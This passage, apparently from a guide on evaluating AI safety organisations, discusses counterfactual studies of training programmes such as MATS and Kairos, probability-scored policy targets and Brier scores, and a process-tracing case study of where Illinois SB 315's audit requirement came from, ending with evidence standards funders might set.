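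Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to find a safety job on their own, so the programme may make the least difference to them. This argument is reasonable for job placements but less convincing for results such as a new research organisation, because a capable person who already has a safety job might still need a co-founder, a mentor or encouragement to start one.

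Comparing applicants just above and just below the admission line helps a programme decide whether to take 40 people instead of 30. Deciding whether the programme should exist requires evidence about everyone in it, including the few who achieve most, for whom detailed case histories checked by an outsider may be the best evidence available. An evaluator could also admit all the strongest applicants, randomly assign them to start in January or July, and compare the two groups before the second starts. This would reject none of them, but it would show only what happened in the first six months and would delay half of them.

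### Counting time gained

Kidd says the main aim of MATS is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. If AI is advancing quickly, getting someone into the field a year earlier may be very valuable, even if they would have entered it eventually. A single check on who has a job can miss or exaggerate this gain. In the invented example below, an evaluator checks participants and applicants who narrowly missed a place once a year.

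| Time since the admission decision | Participants in safety jobs | Near misses in safety jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| 2 years | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| 3 years | 50% | 50% | None |

A check after one year would suggest that the programme had brought a fifth of its participants into the field, and a check after three years that it had done nothing. It had in fact brought people in sooner. If the gap opens and closes steadily between checks, the average participant gains

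(0 + 0.2)/2 + (0.2 + 0.1)/2 + (0.1 + 0)/2 = 0.3 years

of safety work, or about nine years for a class of 30. Start dates are often public, so an evaluator could calculate this without another survey. As with Kairos's estimate, she should include people who still have no safety job.

### A study for a team of three

A team of three that has run two classes of 30 could do a useful study with the records it already has. It would find out which of the 60 applicants it admitted, and which of the 60 highest-scoring applicants it rejected, were working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admissions decision.

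The team first has to settle whether it may use the applicants' data. Applicants supplied it so that the programme could decide whom to admit, and studying their careers is a different purpose. Thomas-Walters advises either asking past applicants for consent or documenting a legitimate-interests assessment, which is a written case for using personal data without consent. She also recommends removing names before the analysis and never reporting on individuals. Asking for consent is more respectful, but applicants with a safety job may be more willing to agree, which would distort the result. For future classes, the team can ask for consent with a checkbox on the application form.

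| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Write a one-page plan that defines a safety job, lists both groups by number and fixes the analysis, and post it publicly | 8 |
| Complete the privacy assessment | 10 |
| Prepare a mixed list of the 120 people that doesn't show who got in | 4 |
| Have an outsider look up each person's work history, at 15 minutes each | 30 |
| Offer $20 to anyone the outsider couldn't find, in return for a short survey | 6 |
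| Ask participants' employers whom they would have hired instead | 10 |
| Calculate the results and write two pages | 12 |

This comes to 80 hours, or about 1.5% of the team's working year. Paying the outsider $50 an hour would add $1,500, and the survey would add perhaps $600. The outsider may see the programme on someone's profile, so a colleague should reduce each work history to job titles, employers and dates before anyone decides what counts as a safety job.

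The plan should be public because a team could otherwise analyse the data privately and publish only a good result. The team should also state in the plan what it will do if the result is bad, such as admitting more people who have never applied to another safety programme. It could also compare the 30 lowest-scoring participants with the 30 highest-scoring near misses. These two groups are more alike, but too small to show much on their own.

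Suppose that 27 of the 60 participants (45%) have safety jobs, against 16 of the 60 near misses (27%). The gap is 18 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17. This is decent evidence that the groups differ, but the size of the difference is very uncertain, and some of it will be due to the participants' higher scores. If employers say they had an equally good runner-up for 20 of the 27 jobs, the team should report that next to the gap. Two more classes would reduce the margin to about 12 points, if the team keeps the same definition of a safety job and chooses near misses the same way.

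## Setting and checking targets for policy work

An organisation that campaigns for a law usually can't make the kind of comparison a training programme can make between the people it admitted and those it turned away, because one legislature takes one vote on one bill. Other states are a poor substitute because campaigners choose states where they expect to win, and those states might have passed the law anyway. Legislators also copy each other, so a campaign in New York can change the law in Illinois, and comparing the two states would then understate the campaign's effect.

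Organisations can randomise some small steps in policy work. An organisation that plans to have its supporters email 100 legislators could pick 50 at random, have supporters email only those, and count how many in each group co-sponsor the bill. But legislators talk to one another, and the final vote happens only once. For most policy work, the best an organisation can do is write down what it expects before the decision and look for evidence of its influence afterwards.

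### Targets with probabilities

In 2026, Jack Lewars, whose firm Ultra Philanthropy advises large donors, proposed a simple way to set and check targets. Before the donor sends money, the donor and the organisation agree in writing on a few outcomes, and the organisation estimates the probability of each. Once a year, they score every outcome, including the failures. Lewars accepts that the impact of policy work is extremely hard to evaluate, but he thinks monitoring the work is routine.

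His example is a climate advocacy group in the United States, which agreed these targets with his firm in 2025.

| Target | Probability |
|---|---|
| Protect a subsidy for the Department of Energy's loan office, and defend the department's other funding | 25% |
| Keep tax credits for advanced geothermal and nuclear power until at least 2029, with viable limits on foreign involvement | 60% |
| Pass the PROVE IT Act, on the emissions intensity of goods, in the 2025–26 Congress | House 20%, Senate 30% |
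| Pass a reworked carbon border adjustment in the 2027–28 Congress | House 20%, Senate 25% |
| Pass an Energy Act with meaningful regulatory reform in 2027 | House 15%, Senate 30% |
| Pass the same kind of Energy Act in 2029 | House 20%, Senate 30% |
| Pass bipartisan permitting reform in the 2025–26 Congress | 65% |
| If that fails, lay the groundwork for passing it in the next Congress | 75%, if Democrats control the House |

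Attaching a probability to each target makes it harder to oversell the work. Lewars finds that fundraising staff often send donors a list of impressive milestones, and that asking the programme staff for probabilities shows how likely each one is to be met. The probabilities also expose targets that are too easy. If a group is 95% sure of everything on its list, he looks more closely at whether it is ambitious enough and whether the outcomes matter. High probabilities can still be fine, for example when a health charity is 85% confident of reaching 10,000 people with a cheap treatment.

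The climate group's list is far better than a promise to hold 50 meetings, but some of it would be hard to score because people could disagree about whether a reform was "meaningful" or whether the group had laid the groundwork for a bill. The list also gives separate probabilities for the House and the Senate, although a bill must pass both to become law. The PROVE IT Act would have a 6% chance of passing both if the chambers acted independently, and a 20% chance if the House passed it only when the Senate did too. A donor who cares about the bill becoming law should ask for the probability that it passes both chambers.

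### Scoring the forecasts

A *Brier score* measures how good a set of forecasts was. It is the average squared gap between each forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the donor scores four of the climate group's forecasts, 25%, 60%, 20% and 65%, and that the second and fourth come true. The score is

(0.25² + 0.40² + 0.20² + 0.35²) / 4 ≈ 0.096

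Lower is better. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

The score rewards honesty. If an event has a true chance p and the group states a chance q, its score for that event will on average be

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event, so the group can't reduce it. The second term is the penalty for misstating the chance. A group that claims 60% for something with a 25% chance adds about 0.12 to its average score for that target. But the penalty comes a year after the grant, so it will mainly deter groups that expect to apply again.

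Four targets are too few to show that a group is *calibrated*, meaning that the things it calls 60% likely happen about 60% of the time, even when its score is as good as 0.096. All four events went the way the group thought more likely, so 0.096 was the best score its forecasts could get. If those forecasts were exactly right, all four events would go that way only 23% of the time, and the group's average score would be 0.204. If the group had instead doubled the true chances to impress the donor, the same four results would still occur 8% of the time. The results therefore favour accurate forecasts over doubled ones by only about three to one.

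If events that grantees forecast at 60% happen only 40% of the time, a donor would need about 47 such forecasts to have an 80% chance of noticing. Twelve organisations with four targets each would supply 48 forecasts a year, at various probabilities. The donor could use these to check whether its grantees tend to exaggerate their chances, but not to tell which ones do. One election could also cause a dozen of the targets to be missed, in which case the 48 forecasts would provide much less information than 48 independent ones.

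Donors shouldn't use the scores to rank organisations, because easy targets produce better scores. A group that is rightly 95% sure of meeting each of its targets will average about 0.05. A fairer method is to compare each group's score with the average it would get if the probabilities it forecast were right. For the climate group, that average is 0.204.

A good score also doesn't show that the group caused anything. To get at that, the donor could ask for a second probability, the chance of the same outcome without the group's work. Suppose the group puts the survival of the tax credits at 60% with its work and 50% without it. If the credits survive, the chance that its work made the difference is

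(0.60 − 0.50) / 0.60 ≈ 17%

assuming that its work never turns a win into a loss. The group has hit its target, but five times out of six the credits would have survived anyway. Nobody can score the second probability, since nobody sees what happens without the group, but the donor can compare it with the figures other groups give for the same bill.

### What to count

Many policy organisations report outputs as though they were results. Torchbearer Community's *Our impact* lists hundreds of lawmakers contacted, dozens of meetings with politicians and 140,000 messages sent jointly with ControlAI, another campaign group, to lawmakers. These figures show that people are taking part, which a young volunteer movement needs to know. But the message count would be the same whether the messages changed votes or lawmakers' staff deleted them unread. The number of lawmakers who took a public position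 after hearing from the group would be more informative.

Lewars describes a project that presented 20 policy recommendations as a success in a report to one of his clients. The donor had to press the project to learn that governments had implemented only four of them (20%), even partially. That could be a good result, since most recommendations are never implemented.

Access to decision-makers can mislead in the same way. Lewars recalls an organisation reporting that someone it had placed in government had written the memo that went to the US National Security Council on an AI safety decision. About a week earlier, the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite of what it recommended. Placing the author was an achievement, and the memo reached the right people, but it didn't change the decision. Invitations to testify and citations in official reports can also come without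 any effect on decisions.

Better indicators track a proposal through the stages of a decision. In February, the six-person organisation decided against campaigning for a law on access to AI companies' records because nobody on the team knew how. If a state legislator later asks for help with such a law, the organisation might agree these targets with its funder.

| Target | Probability | Evidence |
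|---|---|---|
| By March, a legislator introduces a bill that lets the regulator demand a company's records after an incident | 60% | The bill |
| By June, the bill leaves committee with that power intact | 35% | The committee's amended text |
| By December, the bill becomes law with that power intact | 15% | The signed law |
| Within a year of the law taking effect, an investigator uses the power to get records that a company had refused to hand over | 8% | A call to the regulator |

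The words "with that power intact" matter because legislators often save a bill by removing its most contested part. The last target is the least likely to be met and the closest to the organisation's goal of better investigations.

Each target depends on the ones above it, so if no legislator introduces the bill, all four fail, and scoring them separately would count one failure four times. To avoid this, the organisation can also write down the chance of each step if the one before it succeeds (here 60%, 58%, 43% and 53%) and score only the steps the bill reaches.

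### Finding out who influenced a decision

Once a legislature has acted, an evaluator can try to work out why by using *contribution analysis*, which John Mayne developed for programmes that have no comparison group. She first states exactly what contribution she is looking for, then writes down the theory of change and the other things that could explain the result. She collects the existing evidence and writes an account of what the programme contributed. Then she looks for more evidence on the points a sceptic would attack, and revises the account.

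Mayne thought it reasonable to conclude that a programme had contributed to a result if its theory was plausible, its staff had done the planned work, the expected steps had followed, and the evaluator had accounted for other influences. The last condition is usually the hardest to meet when a campaign has succeeded. A group that met the right legislators and got the law it wanted can easily meet the first three, even if every legislator had decided how to vote before the meetings.

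*Process tracing* is a way to test those other explanations within a single case. The evaluator looks for clues and sorts them by whether each is necessary for a claim to be true and whether it is sufficient to establish the claim. The names in the table come from the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. The claim being tested is that the six-person organisation's proposal was the source of the clause on records.

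| Kind of clue | Necessary? | Sufficient? | Example | A 50% estimate becomes, if the clue turns up | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | No | No | The bill's sponsor praised the organisation in a speech | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | Yes | No | The organisation sent its proposal before anyone drafted the clause | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | No | Yes | The clause repeats an odd mistake from the proposal | 94% | 42% |
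| Doubly decisive | Yes | Yes | The complete drafting file shows where the clause came from | 98% | 5% |

The estimates come from Bayes' rule, using invented chances of finding each clue. The evaluator might have a 95% chance of finding the hoop clue if the claim is true and 50% if it is false. For the smoking gun, the chances are 30% and 2%. Few real clues are strictly necessary or sufficient, so the estimates never reach 0% or 100%.

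Hoop clues are worth checking early because they are often just dates, and failing one can end the inquiry. The absence of a smoking gun is much weaker evidence against a claim, since most true claims don't have one.

#### Asking officials

Some of the best clues about a group's influence come from the people involved in the policy decision. Lewars says phoning congressional staff to ask how influential a group was can be surprisingly effective. But officials may be polite about a group they like, forget who gave them an idea, or prefer to take the credit themselves.

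An evaluator can reduce these problems by choosing interviewees from the public record instead of a list supplied by the organisation, and by including at least one opponent of the bill. She should ask where the clause came from before she mentions the organisation. If three out of six officials name it unprompted, that is better evidence than if all six agree, when asked, that it was helpful. The *bellwether interview* is a similar technique in which well-placed people don't know beforehand which issue interests the evaluator, so she can see whether they raise it themselves.

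### Where Illinois's audit requirement came from

Illinois's SB 315 is a good law to trace because much of the evidence is public. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) calls the law's requirement for annual third-party audits the first in the nation. According to DLA Piper (2026), large AI developers must hire a third party every year from 1 January 2028 to check whether they comply with the law's provisions on safety frameworks.

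Digital Policy Alert records that the bill began in January 2025 as an amendment to a law on predatory lending. The text on AI came from an amendment that Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 11 May 2026. Comparing the bill's audit clause with earlier bills gives some idea of its origins.

| Bill | Date | Audit clause |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | 2024 | "annually retain a third-party auditor to perform an independent audit of compliance" |
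| Illinois HB 3506 | February 2025 | "retain a reputable third-party auditor to produce a report", at least once a year |
| Illinois SB 3261 | Early 2026 | The same phrase as HB 3506 |
| Illinois SB 3312 | February 2026 | None in the official synopsis |
| Illinois SB 315 | May 2026 | "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" |

The idea had reached the Illinois legislature well before SB 315. Representative Daniel Didech filed *HB3506* (Illinois General Assembly, 2025) in February 2025, and it passed a committee by seven votes to four before stalling in April. Edly-Allen's SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (Illinois General Assembly), used the same wording as Didech's bill. Her other bill, *SB3312* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), had the title that SB 315 later took, but its synopsis doesn't mention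 audits.

The wording in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) is much closer to California's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It could have come directly from SB 1047 or through another bill. New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, is an obvious candidate because it also required annual audits when the governor signed it, according to Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says that New York later removed the requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, but WTOP News reports that a single audit remained.

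#### Testing one group's claim

Suppose an evaluator wants to test the claim that Illinois would have no audit requirement without Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI safety laws. The nonprofit is one of several groups that might have influenced the requirement.

The claim passes an easy hoop test. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) reports that the group's policy director, Scott Wisor, testified in April, a month before the amendment. But so did people from several other organisations, including some who opposed state regulation. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that Secure AI supported the audits. This is only straw-in-the-wind evidence, because the group would presumably have supported them even if it had no influence.

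The best evidence of Secure AI's influence concerns the bill's details. In committee, the Senate's Republican leader said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Later amendments clarified who could carry out an audit and what it should cover. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reports that these and other amendments drew on requests from Secure AI, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and Senate Republicans, but doesn't say who asked for which change. This is decent evidence that Secure AI helped to shape the final law, but weak evidence that the law would otherwise have had no audits.

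The simplest of several other explanations is that the sponsors already wanted audits, as their earlier bills suggest. Didech told CBS News that lawmakers looked into whether enough firms could do the work and were "comfortable keeping it in the bill". To challenge this explanation, Secure AI would have to show that it influenced Didech before February 2025, or that it persuaded the sponsors to keep the clause when they were about to drop it in 2026.

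Other advocates could claim some credit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had pushed for audits in California and New York. Another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticised California's 2025 law in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) for having no systematic way to verify that companies comply. Co-sponsors of SB 1047, including Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, may have influenced the Illinois wording without working in Illinois.

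AI companies may have mattered more than any of these groups. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both hired lobbyists in the state capital, and both companies endorsed SB 315. Anthropic had already backed SB 3261, which included audits. OpenAI had backed a different bill that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). OpenAI said it wanted matching state laws that would amount to a national standard. That explains why it supported a bill modelled on California's and New York's laws, but not why it accepted audits, the one major requirement those laws lacked. It may have accepted them to avoid something it liked less. Edly-Allen told Moore that she had moved from her stricter bill to SB 315 because of "recommendations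 and red lines" in the negotiations, and an evaluator should ask her whose red lines they were.

New York offers a rough comparison. Advocates there also wanted annual audits and legislators passed them, but the requirement did not survive. In Illinois it survived opposition from trade groups such as TechNet and NetChoice, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the two companies opposed the audits in New York, their change of position would be a strong candidate to explain the different outcomes. The evaluator would need another explanation, perhaps the sponsors, if the companies took the same position in both states.

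On the public evidence, Secure AI can reasonably say that it contributed to how the audits will work. An evaluator might learn more from about eight phone calls to the sponsors' staff, the House lawyers, the emergency management agency, the Republican leader's office, the two companies and one of the trade groups. An email from Secure AI containing the clause, dated before 11 May, would come close to proving that Secure AI supplied the wording, but it wouldn't show that the sponsors would otherwise have left audits out.

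#### What the law left out

The trace also shows why a target should specify the content of a provision. SB 3261 would have banned developers from using or deploying models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. It would also have required auditors to report any part of a company's plan that was too unclear to check. The amendment that turned SB 315 into an AI bill contained neither provision. The NYU centre points out that the law's audits check only whether a company follows its own published framework, and that several companies have made commitments too vague to audit.

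Under the Illinois law, a group would meet the target "Illinois requires annual audits of AI companies" but miss the target "Illinois requires auditors to judge whether safeguards are adequate". Lawmakers also moved the first audits from 2027 to 2028, so a group could have missed a target with a date even though the audit clause passed.

### Judging advocates over several campaigns

*The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, 2011) argues that funders should judge advocates over the long run instead of campaign by campaign. Politics is too chaotic for a single win or loss to reveal much about an advocate's skill. Opponents also learn, so a tactic that worked last year may fail this year. The paper recommends that funders look at whether an organisation adapts well, thinks strategically and has influence with the people it deals with.

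The history of AI audit laws suggests that a bill's passage or defeat can be a misleading measure of a group's work. Someone who judged the campaign for SB 1047 in late 2024 would have recorded a defeat, but two years later Illinois had a law with nearly the same audit clause. A group that worked for audits in California, New York and Illinois could have been equally skilful in all three states and succeeded in only one.

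Even over several campaigns, the number of wins is weak evidence of how good a group is. Suppose a good group wins 30% of its campaigns and a poor one wins 15%. After five campaigns, the good group has an 83% chance of at least one win, and the poor one has a 56% chance. A funder therefore has to look at how each group works as well as its record, such as whether it changed its plan when a key legislator lost her seat and whether officials who disagree with it still take its calls.

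Judging organisations by reputation favours older ones, and in such a small field a good reputation may come from friends. A young organisation can show funders forecasts marked with the date they were made and a record of why it changed its plans. Funders can also ask officials outside the field what they think of the organisation.

### Claiming credit in public

Some policy groups object that they would lose their influence if they published evidence of it. Future Matters, a Berlin think tank that has surveyed donors, warns that claiming credit in public can ruin a group's most important relationships. The worry is reasonable, because a legislator who reads that an outside group wrote her bill may not work with that group again, and her opponents may quote the claim against her. When the Illinois House passed SB 315, Anthropic's public statement credited the state's lawmakers, although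 the company had hired a lobbyist and requested amendments.

The six-person organisation can still keep evidence of its role, though it has good reason not to boast about it. It could file its drafts, emails and meeting notes as it goes, and show them in confidence to its funder or an outside evaluator. It should ask officials for permission before sharing their messages. In public, it could say only that the legislature had passed a measure it supported.

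Private claims are harder to check, because other groups never see them and can't object. Funders who support work on the same bill could compare the accounts they receive, or jointly hire one evaluator to interview the officials. A single evaluator would also spare a legislator's staff from answering the same questions for every funder.

The organisation can publish its scored targets without claiming credit, for example by writing "we gave this bill a 15% chance, and it passed". It should wait until the legislative session is over, because opponents who learn that a bill's own supporters give it a 15% chance could use the figure to persuade undecided legislators that the bill isn't worth their vote.

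## Agreeing with funders on what counts as evidence

A policy group can show a funder evidence that it could never publish, but the two still have to agree on what the funder will accept. People in AI safety disagree widely about how much evidence funders should ask for. In 2026, for example, Coefficient Giving gave Kairos $50 million for two years. Kairos had started in mid-2024 and still had only three staff in January 2026. Some commenters on the announcement were delighted, while Thomas-Walters cited the grant in her audit as an example of funding given on thin published evidence.

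Kairos's main published result came from what it called a "shallow retrospective". An AI agent searched for what past participants were now doing, and staff checked each match by hand. They found around 80 people in full-time jobs at AI safety or policy organisations that Kairos considered committed to the mission. Kairos calls the figure conservative, which is plausible because a search like this misses people. It acknowledges that it can't be sure how many of the 80 would have taken such jobs anyway. It thinks its programmes deserve most of the credit in a large fraction of cases, because they reach people early and many of the 80 had dealt with no other AI safety organisation. It also bases this view on surveys from before and after the programmes.

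These are fair reasons to think that Kairos made some difference. But it gives no survey results and no total number of participants, so it is hard to judge the figure of 80, which would be impressive out of 400 people but modest out of 4,000. Much of the grant will pay for new work, such as an incubator and a database of job candidates, and past placements are weak evidence of whether that work will succeed. One commenter suspected that Kairos was overestimating how clear the success criteria were in its new areas.

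### How much proof to demand

Lewars advises agreeing on written targets with probabilities before any grant is paid, and he would want Kairos to do the same. He treats refusal to set targets as a warning sign. But he thinks a donor can reasonably keep funding difficult work that missed every target, provided the donor looked at the results before deciding.

Others want an independent comparison before a funder spends large sums. In the discussion under Thomas-Walters's audit, a commenter familiar with global health wrote that people in that field would want stronger evidence than a participant survey before spending more than a million dollars on a programme. Under that rule, Coefficient Giving might first have paid for a comparison between Kairos's participants and the applicants it narrowly rejected. This would suit a programme that wants money to do more of what it already does, but it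 works less well for an incubator that doesn't exist yet, because there are no past participants to compare.

Ryan Kidd of MATS sees merit in leaving the judgement to specialist grantmakers working in private. He thinks that Coefficient Giving employs most of the best evaluators of AI safety work, and that the job takes detailed knowledge of research and strategy. For example, people in the field seriously disagree about whether training AI models on human feedback makes AI safer or more dangerous. Kidd would prefer an independent study by a team with that knowledge, but expects such a team to be hard to hire. Critics replied that choosing the best available grant is a different job from measuring what a past grant changed, and that knowing AI safety doesn't make someone good at measuring impact.

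Each side is right about different links in a theory of change. An evaluator who knows nothing about AI could find out whether engineers the six-person organisation rejected joined regulators anyway, but she couldn't tell whether the incidents its graduates investigate are related to how a catastrophe would start.

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger argues for betting on people. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a student side project that grew into MATS. The project had no permanent full-time staff, and its first class had five fellows. In 2015 the funder hired Lewis Bollard to lead its farm animal grants, although it worried publicly that someone a couple of years out of law school might lack experience. Berger credits Bollard's team with improving the lives of billions of animals.

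In 2019, nobody could have written a useful list of targets for what MATS became. But Berger chose these cases because they succeeded, and he doesn't say how many similar bets failed. He also discloses that his wife works at MATS. The cases are better evidence for small early grants than for large ones, since $250,000 is half a percent of what Kairos received.

Supporters of *trust-based philanthropy* want funders to ask grantees for very little paperwork. Lewars gives them some of the credit for ending long reports that almost nobody read. Speed gives people who expect powerful AI within a few years a further reason to favour light reporting. One of them complains that good projects often wait three to six months for a decision, and urges individual donors to give faster and accept more failures.

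### The case for waiting

*Ten Reasons Not to Measure Impact* (Gugerty and Karlan, 2018) argues that many organisations shouldn't try to measure their impact yet, and that some never should. This may seem surprising, since Mary Kay Gugerty is a professor of nonprofit management and Dean Karlan is an economist who founded Innovations for Poverty Action, which had run more than 650 randomised trials by 2018.

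Their ten reasons fall into four groups: an impact study wouldn't answer the question, the timing is wrong, nobody could do the study well, or the answer isn't worth the cost. Several apply to the six-person organisation. It is still changing its course, it hasn't tested most of its theory of change, and a class of 20 is too small to reveal anything but a very large effect. If the organisation helps to pass a law, that law will cover the whole state, leaving no comparison group within it.

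Gugerty and Karlan recommend that organisations in this position collect good monitoring data. They list five kinds: what the programme costs, what staff deliver, who takes part, how participants use the programme and what they think of it. They also give four principles for deciding which data to collect.

| Principle | Meaning | For the six-person organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Credible | The data measure what they are supposed to measure, and nobody claims impact without a comparison | Regulators' own investigators mark the staged incident |
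| Actionable | The organisation collects only what it has the means and the will to act on | It drops the satisfaction survey, which has never changed the course |
| Responsible | The benefits outweigh the costs, including the time and privacy of the people who answer | It phones each hiring manager once, with all its questions ready |
| Transportable | The data help to explain why something works, and others can use them | It publishes the exercise and the marking scheme |

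The second principle is probably the most useful when negotiating with a funder. *Measuring Impact Isn't for Everyone*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, argues that information is a waste of money if every possible finding would lead to the same decision. A founder can fairly ask a funder what it would do differently if a given number were twice as high.

The article goes too far in claiming that an impact study with an ambiguous result is worse than no study at all. That is reasonable for expensive household surveys, but looking up 120 people's careers for about $2,000 can rule out very large effects, even when it can't distinguish a small effect from none. Charity Intelligence's *Zero Reasons Not to Measure Impact* accepts everything in the article except the title, which it argues should have referred only to strict randomised trials. That seems right, though an organisation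 that decides to delay an impact study should still set a date for it.

### Evidence that funders keep private

Thomas-Walters found that rigour seemed to fall as funding rose. AI Safety Camp runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and has never had a grant from a major funder. It was the only one of the 17 programmes she studied that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The best-funded organisations tended to share the fewest details.

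Kidd replied that this is a selection effect. He believes AI Safety Camp commissioned the study because its fundraising was going badly, while organisations with plenty of money had little reason to pay for one. The pattern is also loose, since Thomas-Walters judged it by eye across 17 programmes, and MATS, which Kidd says has the most money, was one of the most open. But if rich programmes publish little because nobody makes them, as Kidd's explanation implies, the responsibility lies with funders, and a large funder could change that by asking.

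The assessments of MATS are unpublished, and Kidd expects that Coefficient Giving has studied its other large grantees in similar detail. Publishing these studies would let other donors check the reasoning and help applicants choose where to apply. Outsiders might also find mistakes, as the creator of The Inside View did when Abramovitch and Chen published their estimates for AI safety videos. One participant suggested starting with grants above $10 million, because grantmakers have presumably already done the calculations for those.

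Funders have good reasons to keep some of this private. An assessment may contain frank remarks about named people, and referees will say less if they expect their words to be published. A harsh review from the largest funder could also force a small organisation to close, because other donors would follow its lead. Grantmakers also have little time, as Coefficient Giving says.

These are strong objections to publishing the whole file, but not to publishing a two-page summary. The summary could give the question, the method, the number of people, the result and the main doubts, and the grantee could read it before publication and add a reply. If it took 20 hours at $100 an hour, it would cost $2,000, or 0.004% of a $50 million grant. Open Philanthropy published much more than this when it reviewed MIRI in 2016. Coefficient Giving has said it is considering an internal project to set and share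 clearer standards for how grantees monitor their results, and these summaries would fit naturally into that project.

### How well funders judge

Leaving decisions to funders makes sense only if they judge well, and there is little evidence on whether they do. Future Matters asked 22 major donors, who had chosen well-paid careers in order to give, about AI governance work. Thirteen couldn't tell whether it achieves anything, including four of the six who worked at leading AI companies. The sample is small, possibly none of the donors is a professional grantmaker, and Future Matters itself is partly funded by grants, including $301,600 from Founders Pledge. Still, working at an AI company didn't seem to help donors judge the work. Lewars blames the donors because he thinks they don't ask the right questions before giving.

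Professional grantmakers know more, but applicants often can't see how they decide. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, stopped operating in 2025 after several funders turned it down, and its director published their emails. Open Philanthropy had told him that it had doubts about the group's "political aptitudes" and that the group's counterfactual impact did not clear an especially high bar, but it gave no scores or benchmarks. He wanted to know how many bills a group should have been able to edit for $2 million, how many officials it should have met, or what else it should have achieved.

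The director had previously helped counties allocate money for homelessness services using written scoring rubrics. For example, a rehousing programme could earn up to three points for enrolling its clients in health insurance and up to eight for providing as many homes as it had promised. He proposed that AI safety funders also use rubrics, but be free to overrule the total score if they wrote down why. One grantmaker objected that advocates would then schedule hundreds of useless meetings to raise their scores. The director replied that funders should score the quality of the meetings too.

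He had an obvious personal stake, and an uninformative rejection doesn't prove that the funder had no reasons. The comparison with homelessness also makes AI safety work look easier to evaluate than it is, because anyone can count the beds in a shelter, while experts disagree about whether a given AI law would help. But a funder could publish the weight it gives to each criterion, such as track record or theory of change, without claiming to measure results precisely. Founders would then at least know which weakness to work on.

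An informal survey gives some idea of the judgements behind such decisions. A blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment, especially in grantmaking, to compare the value of things like training a researcher and giving money to a good grantmaker. He kept 50 of the 61 responses. The median answer valued one additional graduate of a programme like MATS as highly as giving $125,000 to a good grantmaker, though answers varied widely. By that measure, Kairos would have to add 400 such researchers to justify its $50 million. If half the people it places would have found similar jobs anyway, it would need 800 placements, ten times the number it identified from its first two years.

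This is only a rough guide, since Kairos also trains generalists and starts new projects. The survey's other results show how unreliable such figures are. Respondents valued a modest improvement in US AI policy at $8.1 million, which one reader thought absurdly low because the US can regulate all the leading AI companies. Others replied that the question had defined the improvement too vaguely to judge whether the figure was too low. Grouping the respondents by experience, or giving more weight to those the blogger trusted, made little difference to the results.

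#### What GiveWell found when it checked

GiveWell, which mostly recommends charities in global health, has begun comparing its predictions for old grants with what happened. Its chief executive thinks this is extremely rare among funders. One of these grants was $17 million for New Incentives, which pays small sums to caregivers in northern Nigeria who bring their children for vaccination. According to GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), staff expected the grant to prevent about 4,000 deaths and now think it prevented about 8,000. The main reason was that the cost per child was about half the predicted $40, because of economies of scale, savings by the charity and a fall in the Nigerian currency.

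The 8,000 is an estimate, since GiveWell combined new figures on costs and enrolment with an older trial. But its staff were wrong by a factor of two even with a trial to work from, on a grant they had nearly turned down. AI safety grantmakers have much less evidence, and they won't be able to check their estimates against a later count of deaths. They could check their forecasts of nearer-term outcomes. If a grantmaker records a forecast of 300 placements from a grant and the grantee reports 90, she learns something about her own judgement as well as about the grantee.

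Another of the checks shows why a funder shouldn't rely only on a grantee's own data. GiveWell had paid for chlorine dispensers at water points, expecting about half of the people there to use them. A separate study in Kenya found much lower use than the charity's monitoring had suggested, and further checks brought the estimate down to about a third of what GiveWell had expected. Staff think most of the discrepancy arose because data collectors departed from the written procedure in several small ways, such as in how they chose households. Because such errors multiply, four honest mistakes that each raised the figure by 32% would together triple it.

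### What to ask for at each stage

A funder and a young organisation can avoid much of this dispute by agreeing that the standard of evidence will rise as the organisation gets older and receives more funding.

| Time since the first grant | What the funder asks for | What the organisation offers | What is too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six months | A theory of change with probabilities, the two links to test first, spending, and who has enrolled | A log of decisions, the results of cheap tests, and records that will allow a comparison later | Placement rates |
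| Six to eighteen months | Results of every stage test, including repeats, and outcomes for everyone who started | Response rates, hiring managers' accounts of the runner-up, and access for an outside reviewer | A precise estimate of the programme's effect |
| After eighteen months | A comparison with people who did not take part, and a programme settled enough to judge | A public plan for the study, and the result whatever it is | Proof of a lower risk of catastrophe |

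The records are easy to forget in the first six months because nobody needs them yet. A training programme should keep applicants' scores, ask their permission to look up their careers, and give every student the staged incident before teaching starts. These tasks take a few hours, but an organisation that puts them off until month 18 may have to wait until month 36 for a comparison it could have made at month 18.

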